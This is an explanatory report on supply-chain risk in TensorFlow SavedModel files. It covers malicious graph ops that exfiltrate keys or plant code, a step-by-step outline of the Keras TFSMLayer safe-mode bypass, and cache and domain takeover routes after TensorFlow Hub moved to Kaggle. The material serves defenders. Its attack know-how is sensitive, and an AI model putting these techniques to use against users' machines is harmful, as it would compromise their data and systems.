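# How TensorFlow's decline changes the supply-chain risk of SavedModel files

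## What is a SavedModel, and how can one carry an attack?

A SavedModel is a directory of files in which TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine learning library, stores a trained model. It holds the numbers the model learned in training and the program that uses them to turn an input into a prediction, so anyone who has the directory can run the model without the source code that built it. For years, companies and researchers have downloaded SavedModels from model hubs (websites for sharing trained models) or passed them from team to team, and run them on their own machines.

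The program inside a SavedModel from a stranger can also harm the machine that runs it, for instance by sending a private file to an outside server. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because the attacker reaches the victim through a component the victim got from someone else.

Most new AI research and most openly released models now use the libraries PyTorch or JAX rather than TensorFlow. Google has merged TensorFlow Hub, its site for sharing SavedModels, into Kaggle Models, and limits its work on TensorFlow to fixes and dependency updates. This decline could reduce the risk, because fewer new SavedModels would circulate. But old ones could also keep running in company systems while the people who used to check them move on to other work.

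### What the directory contains

The official guide, TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format*, describes these parts:

- `saved_model.pb` holds the program. It is a protocol buffer, or protobuf, which is Google's compact binary format for structured data.
- `variables/` holds the learned numbers (the weights), as a checkpoint, the kind of snapshot that TensorFlow also writes during training.
- `assets/` holds files that the program reads, such as a list of the words a language model knows.
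- `assets.extra/` holds files that the program does not use, such as notes for whoever receives the model.
- `fingerprint.pb` holds several hashes, short numbers computed from the contents, which identify that particular SavedModel.

The fingerprint helps tell two SavedModels apart, but it does not prove who made them, and someone who replaces the whole directory replaces the fingerprint too.

The program is a graph, a network of operations, or ops. Each op performs one step, such as multiplying two matrices, and passes its result to the next as a tensor, an array of numbers or text. The file also lists named entry points, called signatures, which specify their inputs and outputs.

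A developer normally writes the model in Python, but TensorFlow doesn't save the Python code in the graph. It traces the Python function, recording the ops it calls, and saves the recording. A server can then run the model without Python installed. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI, pointed out in *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023) that the op for calling Python code does not survive in a SavedModel. An attacker therefore can't simply paste a malicious script into the graph and has to build the attack from the ops that TensorFlow supplies.

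### What happens when it loads and runs

People use a SavedModel in two phases. Loading rebuilds the model in memory, and inference runs it on an input to get an output. The source code of TensorFlow's Python loader shows the order of events in the first phase:

1. The loader reads `saved_model.pb` and rebuilds the graph's functions.
2. It recreates the objects the model needs: variables that are still empty, constants, paths to the asset files, and "resources" such as lookup tables.
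3. It connects the functions to those objects. To get hold of a resource, it may first have to run a function from the file that creates the resource.
4. It fills the variables with the weights from the checkpoint.
5. It initialises the resources, for example by filling a lookup table from a word list.

Steps 3 and 5 can run functions that came with the file. In step 3, the code that does this has the comment "this executes restored functions". So a small part of the graph can run before anyone asks the model for a prediction.

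During inference, the user or another program picks a signature and supplies the input. TensorFlow then runs the ops behind that signature and returns the result.

Most ops only do arithmetic, but some can access files or a network. HiddenLayer's researchers built small test models with three file ops: one reads a file, one writes a file, and one lists the files whose names match a pattern. All three have legitimate uses. For example, an image classifier may well read its pictures from disk. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 1,083 TensorFlow functions that persist in a saved model, some of which can send messages over a network.

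An attacker can use these to steal data and gain access to the victim's machine. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, ran four test attacks that Zhu's group had published. One read a private file, such as a key for logging in to other machines, and sent it to the attacker. Another revealed the victim's network address. A third added the attacker's key to the list of keys the victim's machine accepts, which lets the attacker log in. The last wrote a Python file that replaces a widely used library, so the attacker's code runs the next time another program imports that library. A graph with no Python in it can therefore still lead to arbitrary code execution, meaning that the attacker can run any code they like.

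Cutting the machine off from the internet does not stop every attack. HiddenLayer made an image model that leaked a file piece by piece through its predictions, but only when it received particular images. The company also thought TensorFlow's ops could be used to wipe a disk, tamper with training data or build crude ransomware, but it did not demonstrate this.

The graph runs with the permissions of the process that executes it. A malicious graph can do little under a server account that can read the model folder and little else. If a data scientist opens the same file on a laptop, the graph can access every document and key that the data scientist can.

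### Is loading enough, or does someone have to run the model?

The attacks published so far on plain TensorFlow graphs require someone to run the model. Digregorio and colleagues describe the abuse of TensorFlow ops as happening at inference. JFrog, a software company, classifies the threat as one of loading the model in its catalogue entry *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators*. But JFrog's examples put the file ops in the function that runs when someone calls the model, so they illustrate harm at inference.

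Loading still can't be assumed to be safe. Apart from the loader's own steps, content from the file can run during loading in at least three known ways.

A SavedModel from TensorFlow 1 can name a "main op", which TensorFlow's *Module: tf.saved_model.main_op* defines as a sequence of operations that runs as part of loading. When TensorFlow 2 opens such a file, its loader for the older format restores this initialisation step along with the rest of the model.

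A SavedModel can also carry an attack through Keras, a library for building models that was once part of TensorFlow. Developers can put any Python code in a Keras component called a Lambda layer. Keras 2 stores its own description of the layers beside the graph and rebuilds them from it, so a SavedModel can include Python code that the graph could not hold. The CERT Coordination Center warned in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) that such code can run when a program loads the model. Keras added a "safe mode" that refuses Lambda layers, but the check did not cover models in the older SavedModel format.

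The third case arises on servers. TensorFlow Serving, Google's program for answering prediction requests over a network, is slow to answer the first request to a newly loaded model. TensorFlow's *SavedModel Warmup* explains that a publisher can avoid this delay by putting up to 1,000 sample requests in the `assets.extra` folder, and that the server runs them while it loads the model. A malicious op on the normal prediction path would then run before any customer sent a request.

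A file in another format can also cause a SavedModel to be loaded, so someone who has never knowingly downloaded a SavedModel could still be attacked through one. *CVE-2026-1462 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a file in Keras's newer `.keras` format that makes Keras load an attacker's SavedModel from another location, even in safe mode. The attacker's code then runs at inference.

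### "Models are programs"

TensorFlow's developers write in their security policy that models are programs and that using an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. They advise anyone who needs to run one to use a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. They count a problem as a vulnerability only if it occurs in a use they have described as safe. Running untrusted models is not such a use, so they do not count a graph that steals files as a vulnerability in TensorFlow.

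Google has applied this rule to real reports. When HiddenLayer reported the file ops in 2023, Google replied that the issue was not severe enough to track as a security bug and recommended a sandbox. A year later, Google argued that Lambda layers were not a vulnerability because the documentation already covered them. The CERT Coordination Center still published a CVE (a numbered public record of a software flaw) to give users a reason to upgrade Keras.

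So no patch removes the basic risk, and the newest release of TensorFlow will run a malicious graph just as an old one does. Google could in theory remove the file ops, but JFrog notes that many legitimate models use them, for example to read input from a path the user supplies, and those models would stop working.

The policy is reasonable as a description of the technology, just as Python's ability to run malicious scripts is not considered a flaw in Python. The CERT Coordination Center's objection concerns the people who download models. Many of them may assume that a model loaded with a trusted library will only compute a prediction. The policy leaves these users to protect themselves, but some do not know that they need to. Protection is also difficult because, according to the same policy, there are currently no good ways to detect malicious models.

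### How other formats compare

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects and for a long time the usual way to store PyTorch models, is more dangerous to open than a SavedModel. A pickle file can make a program run any Python code as soon as the program loads it. A SavedModel limits the attacker to TensorFlow's ops, and most of the harm happens at inference. This advantage is modest in practice. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) classes both formats as allowing arbitrary code execution by design.

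Weights-only formats such as safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, store arrays of numbers and no program, so opening a file in one of these formats should not run any code. But the user still needs separate code that defines the model, and has to trust the source of that code. Even weights can do damage if the code uses them carelessly. TensorFlow's developers give the example of a program that builds a file path from a stored text variable, which a malicious checkpoint could change to redirect the program to a different file.

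The danger in a SavedModel comes from what TensorFlow's ops can do, not from storing a graph. ONNX, a format for exchanging models between libraries, also stores a graph, but it permits only a limited set of predefined ops, and Digregorio and colleagues judge arbitrary code execution unlikely there.

### Three routes to a victim

The most familiar route is a malicious model on a hub. The attacker uploads a SavedModel that looks useful, or adds a few ops to a popular model and publishes the altered copy. The attacker can also send such a file by email or through a shared folder. Digregorio and colleagues cite monitoring of Hugging Face, the largest model hub, that found 91 malicious models in three months. That monitoring looked for known pickle attacks, however, so it shows that attackers use hubs but is weak evidence about SavedModels.

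An attacker can also replace a trusted model in storage. The attacker needs write access to the place where an organisation keeps its models, perhaps through a stolen password or a badly configured cloud folder. The server then loads the replacement, even if the original came from a reputable source and someone inspected it on arrival. Because TensorFlow Serving finds models in folders with version numbers, the replacement can pass for a routine update. Digregorio and colleagues assume in both their papers that the attacker has no prior access to the victim's system, so they did not study such swaps.

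The remaining route is a crafted model that exploits a bug in TensorFlow itself. Much of TensorFlow is written in C++, where a mistake in handling memory can let an attacker take over the program with carefully chosen data. An ordinary graph can already write files without such a bug. One likely reason to exploit one anyway is that a graph with no file or network ops would pass a scanner that searches for them.

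Installing patches helps protect a machine against such bugs. But TensorFlow's developers count a memory error as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through "production-grade, benign models". An error that lets a malicious image hijack a benign image classifier would qualify, but one that only a malicious graph can trigger would not, although the maintainers may still fix it as an ordinary bug.

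### Inflow, stock and security attention

TensorFlow's decline affects these routes differently. Treating "use of TensorFlow" as a single number can easily lead to errors, so three quantities need to be considered separately.

Inflow is the number of SavedModels that organisations bring in from outside during a given period, such as a year. It matters most for malicious models on hubs. Halving the inflow halves the number of malicious SavedModels that arrive, provided that the malicious share stays the same. That share could fall if attackers also lose interest in TensorFlow, or rise if careful publishers are the first to leave.

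Stock is the number of SavedModels in service at a given time. It grows through inflow and through the models that organisations build themselves, and it shrinks only when someone retires a model. Inflow can therefore drop to almost nothing while the stock hardly changes. An intruder could replace any SavedModel in service, and each one needs a running copy of TensorFlow that somebody has to keep up to date. The stock may also contain malicious files from earlier years that nobody has noticed, since a malicious graph can behave normally until it receives a particular input. A legacy SavedModel is one that is still in service although its makers no longer develop it.

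Security attention is the work that maintainers, researchers and the makers of model scanners (tools that inspect model files for malicious behaviour) put into finding and fixing problems. It is harder to count than files, and patches, scanner rules and published research are only indirect signs of it. It cannot remove the risk of running someone else's graph, but it affects how likely anyone is to catch a malicious file or fix a bug. The important measure is the amount of attention per SavedModel in service. If the number of SavedModels in service fell by half and security attention fell by nine tenths, each remaining SavedModel would get a fifth of the scrutiny it had before.

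## How far has TensorFlow declined, and are new SavedModels still being made?

TensorFlow has lost most of its share of research and newly released open models. It has lost much less among ordinary developers, and one set of commercial data still puts it ahead of PyTorch in companies. These figures come from different years and measure different things, so they can be used to support both the claim that TensorFlow is dead and the claim that it leads in production. None of them is a count of SavedModels. A researcher can use TensorFlow for a paper without publishing the model, and a team that trains in JAX can still export a SavedModel for serving.

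### Research papers

Researchers switched early. O'Reilly's *One simple graphic* charts how many arXiv preprints mention each library. Between January and June 2019, about 1,800 mentioned TensorFlow and a similar number mentioned PyTorch. PyTorch mentions had grown by 194% in a year, so there must have been roughly a third as many in early 2018. The counts come from full-text searches, so they include papers that only name a library in passing, for instance to compare speeds.

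PyTorch's lead was larger in counts of papers that actually used a library. At the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI, 166 papers used PyTorch and 74 used TensorFlow, according to Futurum Group's *With the Rise of PyTorch TensorFlow's Deep Learning Dominance May Be Waning*. PyTorch's share of the combined total was 69%. The online magazine The Gradient found a PyTorch majority at every major AI conference that year.

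PyTorch's *2024 year in review* (2024) put the library's share of AI research implementations in 2024 at over 70%, based on the annual report of the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation is the parent organisation of the PyTorch project, so the figure comes from an interested party. It also has a different denominator from the NeurIPS figure, which leaves out every paper that used neither library, while the 2024 figure is a share of all implementations, including those in JAX and other frameworks. The small difference between the two percentages therefore doesn't show that PyTorch gained almost nothing in five years.

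Newer figures are scarce because the best public record has ended. Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their source code, let people track which libraries researchers used. Its owner, Meta, closed it in July 2025, as CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* reports. The raw data are still public, but Coursera's *Papers With Code* dates their last update to 8 September 2025. Anyone who wants a figure for 2026 would have to collect the papers and count again.

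### Where the 85% figure comes from

The most frequently quoted figure is higher, with PyTorch used in 85% of deep learning papers. *PyTorch vs. TensorFlow* (2026), a guide from JetBrains, the company that makes the PyCharm code editor, repeated the figure in May and specified that it referred to papers presented at top AI conferences.

JetBrains links the figure to *TensorFlow vs PyTorch*, a post by an engineer, Hayes, on the blog of the web hosting company Leapcell. Hayes wrote that around 85% of deep learning papers use PyTorch, but did not name a study, a year or a method. Hayes did not mention conferences either, so JetBrains seems to have added that detail.

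Another number in the same post is a reason for caution. Hayes gave PyTorch a 55% "production share" in the third quarter of 2025, but the Japanese version of the post is dated 16 June 2025, two weeks before that quarter began. Someone may have edited the English text later, or the number may have been a forecast.

PyTorch leads in research. It had a clear majority at the main conferences by 2019 and, according to its own foundation, more than 70% of research implementations in 2024. The 85% figure could be about right, but nobody can check it, so it is better to drop it.

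### Open model releases

Model releases affect the supply of SavedModels more than papers do, because people can only download models that someone has released. JetBrains counts more than 220,000 PyTorch-compatible models on Hugging Face, about fifteen times as many as the around 15,000 for TensorFlow.

JetBrains gives no date for this count, and it looks old. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports more than 750,000 checkpoints that work with Transformers, the company's library for loading and running models. PyTorch has long been the main way to run them. There are therefore probably far more than 220,000 PyTorch models, and they probably outnumber TensorFlow models by more than fifteen to one.

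The gap is smaller in *Evidence-Driven Decision Support for AI Model Selection in Research Software Engineering* (2025), which compiled a dataset of AI libraries and the models each supports. PyTorch supported 326 models and TensorFlow 90, fewer than the language-processing library spaCy (156) and scikit-learn (125), a library for more traditional machine learning. Such a dataset includes a library if it can handle a model, even if the model is old and few people still publish with the library, which may be why TensorFlow does better here than in the count of uploads.

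Most of the TensorFlow models on Hugging Face are probably not SavedModels. When developers used Transformers to publish TensorFlow weights, the library normally wrote a single file called `tf_model.h5`. This file has no graph in which an attacker could hide a file op, because it contains only the weights, and the code that uses them is part of the Transformers library. The 15,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to the number of SavedModels and probably overstates it.

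### Transformers 5 ends TensorFlow support

On 1 December 2025 Hugging Face published the first release candidate of Transformers 5. With it the company began to phase out support for TensorFlow and for Flax, a neural network library built on JAX. PyTorch became the only backend, the library that does the computing.

Hugging Face presented this as part of an effort to simplify the code. The library has grown from 40 model architectures to more than 400 in five years, and the team adds one to three new models every week. Each extra backend means more versions of each model to write, test and repair.

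Few other libraries could have affected the supply as much. People and automated systems install Transformers more than 3 million times a day, up from 20,000 under version 4. Many developers could get a new language model in TensorFlow only because Transformers provided it. Under version 5, anyone who wants a new architecture in TensorFlow has to write it by hand or convert the PyTorch model.

Hugging Face said it is working with partners to keep its models compatible with JAX, but its announcement contains no similar plan for TensorFlow.

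Version 4 could export a TensorFlow model as a SavedModel, which gave developers a short route from a model on the hub to TensorFlow Serving. Developers won't have that option for new architectures. But most people who downloaded the weights never exported them this way, so the direct effect on the number of new SavedModels will be smaller than the effect on the number of new TensorFlow weights.

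A company can also download a new language model, adapt it and offer it to customers without ever creating a SavedModel. Hugging Face's announcement describes connections to vLLM and SGLang, which serve language models, and to ONNX Runtime and llama.cpp, which run models on many kinds of machines. Version 5 also has its own server.

Weights already published remain available. Anyone who depends on the TensorFlow versions can keep using an older release of Transformers, and a company with a working text classifier may well prefer that to converting it. Ending support therefore reduces the supply of new models faster than it reduces the use of old ones.

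### Why developers still report using TensorFlow

The largest survey's results are very different from the model hubs' figures. *Python Developers Survey 2024 Results*, from the Python Software Foundation and JetBrains, reports answers collected in October and November 2024 from more than 30,000 Python developers and enthusiasts in almost 200 countries and regions. Digregorio and colleagues cite its usage rates of 60% for PyTorch, 48% for TensorFlow and 30% for Keras.

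Nearly half of developers use TensorFlow even though few new models come out in it. This is partly because developers could name several libraries. The five rates that Digregorio's group lists add up to 227%, including 67% for scikit-learn and 22% for XGBoost, another traditional machine learning library. Someone who does all new work in PyTorch and repairs one old TensorFlow program a year can count as a user of both.

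Model releases also reflect a different group of people from developer surveys. A fairly small number of laboratories and companies produce the models that everyone else downloads, so releases change when those publishers switch libraries. Surveys mostly reach people who maintain applications, analyse data or study, and their habits change more slowly.

Techzine, a technology news site, reports that exactly half of the respondents had less than two years of professional programming experience. Beginners often learn from existing courses and tutorials, many of which date from when TensorFlow was most popular. This could raise the TensorFlow figure without any added use in company systems, although the survey can't show how large the effect is.

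In *Kaggle Chronicles*, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) analysed an archive of about 5.9 million public notebooks, which are documents that mix code, results and text, from Kaggle, Google's website for data science competitions. They examined the import statements, the lines in which a program names the libraries it needs, in data up to June 2025. TensorFlow still led PyTorch in the total since the archive began in 2015, but that total hides a recent change, because PyTorch had been ahead in new code since late 2023.

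The 30% figure for Keras is also an uncertain measure of TensorFlow use. Using Keras once implied using TensorFlow, but *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) notes that Keras 3 also runs on JAX and PyTorch. People can also use TensorFlow without creating SavedModels, as when a student trains a model in a notebook and never saves it.

### Installed systems

The evidence about companies is the weakest, although companies would hold most SavedModels. JetBrains reports that TensorFlow has 37% of the market and PyTorch has 25%, with more than 23,000 companies using TensorFlow and more than 15,800 using PyTorch. For the market shares, it cites 6sense, a firm that sells data on which products companies use.

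Firms like 6sense generally infer which companies use TensorFlow from external evidence such as job advertisements, so a company that advertised for TensorFlow skills once may stay on the list for years. The figures also count companies rather than models, so a bank with 500 TensorFlow models counts the same as a start-up with one forgotten prototype. They are reasonable evidence that TensorFlow remains common in business, but they can't show how many of those companies run SavedModels or whether that number is falling.

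Package downloads would be hard to interpret, though they seem like a more objective measure because the Python Package Index, the main public source of Python libraries, makes its download records available. Automated tests often reinstall a library every time a programmer changes some code, so one busy project can generate thousands of downloads. The counts also miss continued use, such as a server that has run the same TensorFlow installation since 2021. They leave out TensorFlow Serving if a company installs it as a container, a package of a program and everything it needs. Falling downloads would be good evidence that fewer people are building with TensorFlow, but weak evidence that they have switched off what they built before.

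### How JAX and Keras models become SavedModels

TensorFlow could decline as a training tool without an equal decline in SavedModels. Training and serving are separate jobs, and JetBrains writes that many successful teams experiment in PyTorch and then deploy in TensorFlow, though it doesn't give a count. Digregorio and colleagues explain that the SavedModel format is meant for deployment and for exchange between systems, particularly where Python is not available. Those needs remain when researchers change libraries.

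JAX has had a converter, jax2tf, for this purpose. The developer passes it the JAX function that computes a prediction, and it returns a function that TensorFlow can call. The developer then attaches the trained weights as TensorFlow variables and saves the result with TensorFlow's usual command. Recent versions of jax2tf store the whole calculation in a single TensorFlow op, in a form meant for a compiler, instead of translating it into hundreds of separate ops.

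Orbax, a set of tools for saving JAX models, includes a library that exports them as SavedModels with the parts a server needs. Developers can add ordinary TensorFlow steps before the JAX calculation to prepare the input, for example by splitting a sentence into words and looking them up in a vocabulary, and after it to format the output. The SavedModel can then run in TensorFlow Serving without any special handling for JAX.

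In Keras 3, `save` writes a `.keras` file, which a developer can reopen and train further. `export` can write a SavedModel that contains only what is needed for predictions, and this works for Keras models that run on JAX as well as on TensorFlow. The exporter is still under active development. Keras' *Releases* lists a fix in version 3.13.1 for a bug that made the batch size (the number of inputs the model processes at once) variable even when the developer had set a specific size. Version 3.13.0 added export to LiteRT, Google's format for phones and other small devices, so SavedModel is now one of several export options.

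A SavedModel exported from JAX is no safer than any other, because an attacker can export a harmless JAX model and add a file operation to the TensorFlow steps around it.

Google still publishes SavedModels exported from JAX. Perch 2, released in 2025, identifies birds and other animals from sound recordings. The Perch team works in JAX but distributes the model through Kaggle as a SavedModel. Google has also released some health models as SavedModels, including Derm Foundation, which turns photographs of skin into lists of numbers that other programs can use for classification. Many users of these models are ecologists or medical researchers who may have little reason to think of a model file as a program.

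When a company exports a JAX model as a SavedModel for its own server, it adds to the number of SavedModels in service but not to the number uploaded to hubs. The number in service could therefore hold steady, or even grow, while the hubs receive almost no new ones.

### A SavedModel behind a `.keras` file

Counting SavedModels on hubs also misses those that a victim loads through a file in another format. The clearest example is CVE-2026-1462, the flaw in Keras that let a `.keras` file load an attacker's SavedModel.

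A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive containing `config.json`, a text file that describes the model's layers and their settings. Keras rebuilds the model from this description. One kind of layer, TFSMLayer, lets developers use an existing SavedModel as part of a Keras model. Developers have a legitimate use for it because the normal loading command in Keras 3 no longer opens SavedModels. The settings of a TFSMLayer include the path from which Keras should load the SavedModel.

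An attack would go like this:

1. The attacker builds a SavedModel with harmful ops and puts it where the victim's machine can read it, such as a folder in the same download or a shared drive.
2. The attacker makes a `.keras` file whose `config.json` lists a TFSMLayer with the path to that SavedModel.
3. The victim opens the `.keras` file with safe mode on. Keras finds the TFSMLayer in the description and loads the SavedModel.
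4. The victim runs the model on some input, and TensorFlow executes the harmful ops with the victim's permissions.

Safe mode should have stopped the third step. NVD's record lists three causes of the failure: Keras loaded external SavedModels unconditionally, it stored attacker-controlled file paths, and `from_config()`, the function that rebuilds the layer, did not validate its input. Unlike the Lambda layers that safe mode blocked, a TFSMLayer contains no Python code, only the path to a program in another format.

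The attacker has to deliver both the `.keras` file and a SavedModel at the right path. The victim also has to use TensorFlow as the Keras backend, because TFSMLayer doesn't work with any other. Developers who run Keras on JAX or PyTorch are not exposed to this flaw, so TensorFlow's decline reduces the number of possible victims of this attack.

#### Which versions are safe

Keras 3.13.2 fixes this by refusing to rebuild a TFSMLayer from a file unless the user explicitly switches off the protection, according to the release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2*. The developers also added the fix to the older 3.12 series, as NewReleases' *pypi keras 3.12.1* shows.

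The public databases differ on which versions are vulnerable. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists only 3.13.0. The GitHub advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-4F3F-G24H-FR8M* (2026) reproduces, lists every version before 3.13.2. The GitHub range is more accurate, because 3.13.1 came out before the fix and the 3.12 series needed one too, but it wrongly includes 3.12.1. A company that checks its software automatically could therefore miss the vulnerability in 3.13.1 if it relies on OSV, or wrongly flag 3.12.1 if it relies on the GitHub advisory.

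They also differ on severity, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) scores at 8.8 out of 10 and OSV scores at 7.8. Both scores are for an attack that needs no account on the victim's machine but requires the victim to do something, such as open the file. The higher score treats the attack as coming over a network, while the lower one treats it as local. Either is defensible for a file that someone downloads and then opens. GCVE reports that a working demonstration of the attack exists and classes the attack as hard to automate.

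Keras released the fix around the end of January 2026, but the CVE did not appear until 13 April. For about ten weeks, users who relied on CVEs to decide when to update did not know they needed the fix.

The fix restores the user's choice but doesn't change the SavedModel itself. Someone with a legitimate model that contains a TFSMLayer now gets an error and has to turn off safe mode to open the file. This also permits Lambda layers, so the user then has to trust everything in the file.

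Keras has needed further repairs since. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) describes a flaw in version 3.14.0, published in August 2026, that let Lambda layers bypass safe mode when a program had not explicitly turned it on or off. The flaw does not involve SavedModels, but it suggests that safe mode relies on a list of known dangers that developers keep extending. SavedModels were not on that list until early 2026.

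### How large is the inflow?

The number of newly published SavedModels is almost certainly falling. Researchers left TensorFlow years ago, Hugging Face has dropped it from the most widely used model library, and the servers built for new language models don't use the format. Google also merged TensorFlow Hub, the one large website that existed mainly to distribute SavedModels, into Kaggle Models. Some new SavedModels are still published, such as Perch 2, and people may keep exporting them from JAX and Keras for as long as TensorFlow Serving is in use.

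The number of new SavedModels is much less certain, but the 15,000 TensorFlow models on Hugging Face allow a crude estimate. Hugging Face's library gained TensorFlow support in 2019, so if those models accumulated over about six years, people uploaded some 2,500 a year on average. Probably only a minority were SavedModels, and the rate has presumably dropped since the peak. That would mean hundreds or low thousands of new public SavedModels on Hugging Face a year, compared with well over 100,000 new Transformers checkpoints. The estimate leaves out Kaggle and relies on an undated count, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

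The inflow also includes old SavedModels that a company downloads for the first time, such as one from 2019. Old tutorials, scientific papers and internal scripts still link to such models, so downloads could continue for years after the last upload. A growing share of those downloads would be files that their makers no longer maintain.

Hugging Face and Kaggle could answer much of this from their upload and download records. A monthly count of directories that contain `saved_model.pb`, with downloads split by year of upload, would show both the trend and the age of the models people download. It would miss models that suppliers send directly to customers, which only the companies that receive them could count.

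## What did the move from TensorFlow Hub to Kaggle Models change for security?

TensorFlow Hub was the main public source of SavedModels, and old programs still download models through its address, tfhub.dev. Google moved the collection to Kaggle Models between March 2023 and March 2024. The move probably made little difference to a program that requests a fixed version of one of Google's own models. It matters more to people looking for a new SavedModel, because anyone with an account can upload to Kaggle, and Kaggle doesn't document any malware checks.

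### From tfhub.dev to Kaggle

Google began the move by copying the models to Kaggle. On 9 March 2023, Martins (2023) announced in *TensorFlow Hub ❤️ Kaggle* that all of TensorFlow Hub's more than 2,300 models were available there as well.

The two sites ran side by side until 15 November 2023, when Google started redirecting tfhub.dev links to the matching pages on Kaggle. TensorFlow told users they did not have to change their code, since tensorflow_hub, the Python library that downloads the models, would fetch mirrored copies from Kaggle.

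On 18 March 2024 Google deleted the models that had not moved to Kaggle Models. The library's README, which the open source index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists 16 of them, less than 1% of the collection. Ten came from Nvidia, three from the speech recognition developer Silero, two from the fungus identification project Svampeatlas and one from the nature observation site iNaturalist.

The redirect took effect on Google's servers, so users did not need to install anything. A month earlier, in *tensorflow-hub v0.15 has been released*, Gierke (2023) had announced a version of the library that contained only packaging changes, such as a higher minimum Python version. A company's program could therefore fetch its model from tfhub.dev one day and from Kaggle the next without anyone at the company approving or noticing the change.

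### Who can publish

TensorFlow Hub offered models from Google and from outside contributors, who proposed them through a public GitHub repository. Someone at Google had to accept a proposal before the model appeared on the site. This limited who could publish, but it did not necessarily involve inspecting the graph for harmful ops.

Kaggle had a similar barrier at first. During the move, new publishers had to email Kaggle their username, the organisation name they wanted and a link to a profile picture. Google's announcement did not list proof that the applicant belonged to the organisation as a requirement, though Kaggle's staff may have asked for proof in reply.

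That barrier did not last long. The *Changelog* for kagglehub, Kaggle's library for downloads and uploads, lists a model upload command added in January 2024. In its current instructions, Kaggle tells users to upload models under their own username, and Digregorio and colleagues note that people can upload unverified models.

Users therefore identify a publisher on Kaggle mostly by its account name. The name `google` in an address is good evidence that Google published the model, as long as nobody else has gained control of the account. Users can learn much less from the name of a small research group, because few would know which account is the real one.

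The same upload command adds a new version to an existing model, so an attacker who stole a publisher's access token could add a malicious version to a trusted model. On TensorFlow Hub, an outside publisher's new version would have had to go through Google first.

### What happens to an old line of code

Many old programs contain a line such as `hub.load("https://tfhub.dev/google/spice/2")`. It loads version 2 of SPICE, a Google model that estimates the pitch of a sound. Today the line works like this:

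1. The library looks for a copy on the machine's own disk. It names the cache folder after a hash of the address, not of the model's contents. If the folder exists, the library uses whatever is in it, so the user has to trust everyone who can write to the cache.
2. If there is no copy, the library requests the model from tfhub.dev, and the server there redirects the request to Kaggle. HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, confirms that the redirect came from whoever controls tfhub.dev. The user has to trust them to send the request to the right place.
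3. Kaggle sends the SavedModel as a compressed archive. HTTPS protects the archive on the way, but the user has to trust Kaggle and whoever controls the publisher's account.
4. The library unpacks the archive into the cache folder. TensorFlow's description of the download protocol includes no checksum or signature that the library could use to check the contents.
5. TensorFlow loads the SavedModel and later runs it. By this point the user depends entirely on the good intentions of whoever built the graph, and of anyone who could have changed it along the way.

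A version number in the address gives some protection against a later upload replacing the model. In an example from TensorFlow, an old link to an image model leads to a Kaggle address that ends in `versions/2`, so the link would still lead to that version after a later upload. An old address without a number leads to the latest version.

But the version number doesn't guarantee that the files stay the same. According to TensorFlow's documentation, the library relies on the contents of a version never changing, so it keeps its cached copy indefinitely. If someone with access to the storage swapped the files behind version 2, machines with a cached copy would keep using the original, and every other machine would download the replacement without a warning.

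A server can download the same model many times over the years. TensorFlow's *Caching model downloads from TF Hub* gives the system's temporary folder as the default cache location, and many systems empty that folder when they restart. Users can choose a permanent folder instead, but the library never cleans it up, so a bad copy would stay there until someone removed it.

The temporary folder causes another problem on shared computers. Every user of a Linux machine can normally write to it, and anyone can work out the cache folder's name from the model's address. Another user could in principle create that cache folder first and put a malicious SavedModel in it, and the library would then never contact Kaggle.

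### The newer library

Users can avoid tfhub.dev by switching to the kagglehub library, which identifies a model by its name on Kaggle. Kaggle still maintains kagglehub and released version 1.0.2 on 9 June 2026.

| | tensorflow_hub | kagglehub |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the model | tfhub.dev, then Kaggle | Kaggle |
| If the user gives no version number | Latest version | Latest version |
| Integrity check after the download | None in the protocol | Since December 2023 |
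| Check of the publisher's signature | None in the protocol | None in the instructions |
| Default cache | Temporary folder | User's home folder |
| Newest release | January 2024 | June 2026 |

An integrity check compares the downloaded file with an expected hash, which reliably catches a damaged download. If the expected hash comes from Kaggle's own servers, as is usual for this kind of check, an intruder there could replace both the file and the hash, and the check would still pass. It also can't detect a malicious model that the publisher uploaded on purpose.

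A signature can link a file to a particular publisher even if someone tampers with the hub. Kaggle added signing in January 2025 through Sigstore, a public service that keeps a permanent log of signatures. Two weeks later, Kaggle made signing optional because of a problem with a package the feature needed.

Signing also helps only if someone checks the signature. The instructions for version 1.0.2 explain how to download and upload a model but do not mention signatures for either step. The TensorFlow Hub collection moved to Kaggle almost two years before signing was available, so most of those models are probably unsigned.

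Users of kagglehub still have to choose a fixed version themselves. The first example in Kaggle's instructions downloads the latest version of a model, and the next adds a version number. Both use a TensorFlow version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, so even people following the newer library's instructions start by downloading an old SavedModel.

### Replacing a deleted model

A program that used one of the 16 deleted models stops working once its cached copy is gone. The user can ask the publisher for the files, switch to another model or look for a copy that someone else saved. Using a stranger's copy only requires changing one line, because `hub.load` can open a local folder, a cloud storage folder or an archive at any web address.

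The user then has no simple way to tell whether the copy is genuine. The README links to the deleted models' documentation, which is still on GitHub, but it lists no file hashes. An attacker could copy the description, add a few file ops to a similar model and present the result as a saved copy of the original.

This danger is real but small. The 16 models were specialised, and ten belong to a single Nvidia series for spotting defects in industrial products. The danger would be much larger if Google removed thousands of old models at once.

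### Dependence on one domain

Anyone who controls tfhub.dev can decide where old programs get their models. If Google let the registration lapse, a new owner could send a malicious SavedModel to every program that still requests one from that domain. HTTPS would not prevent this, because the new owner could get a valid certificate.

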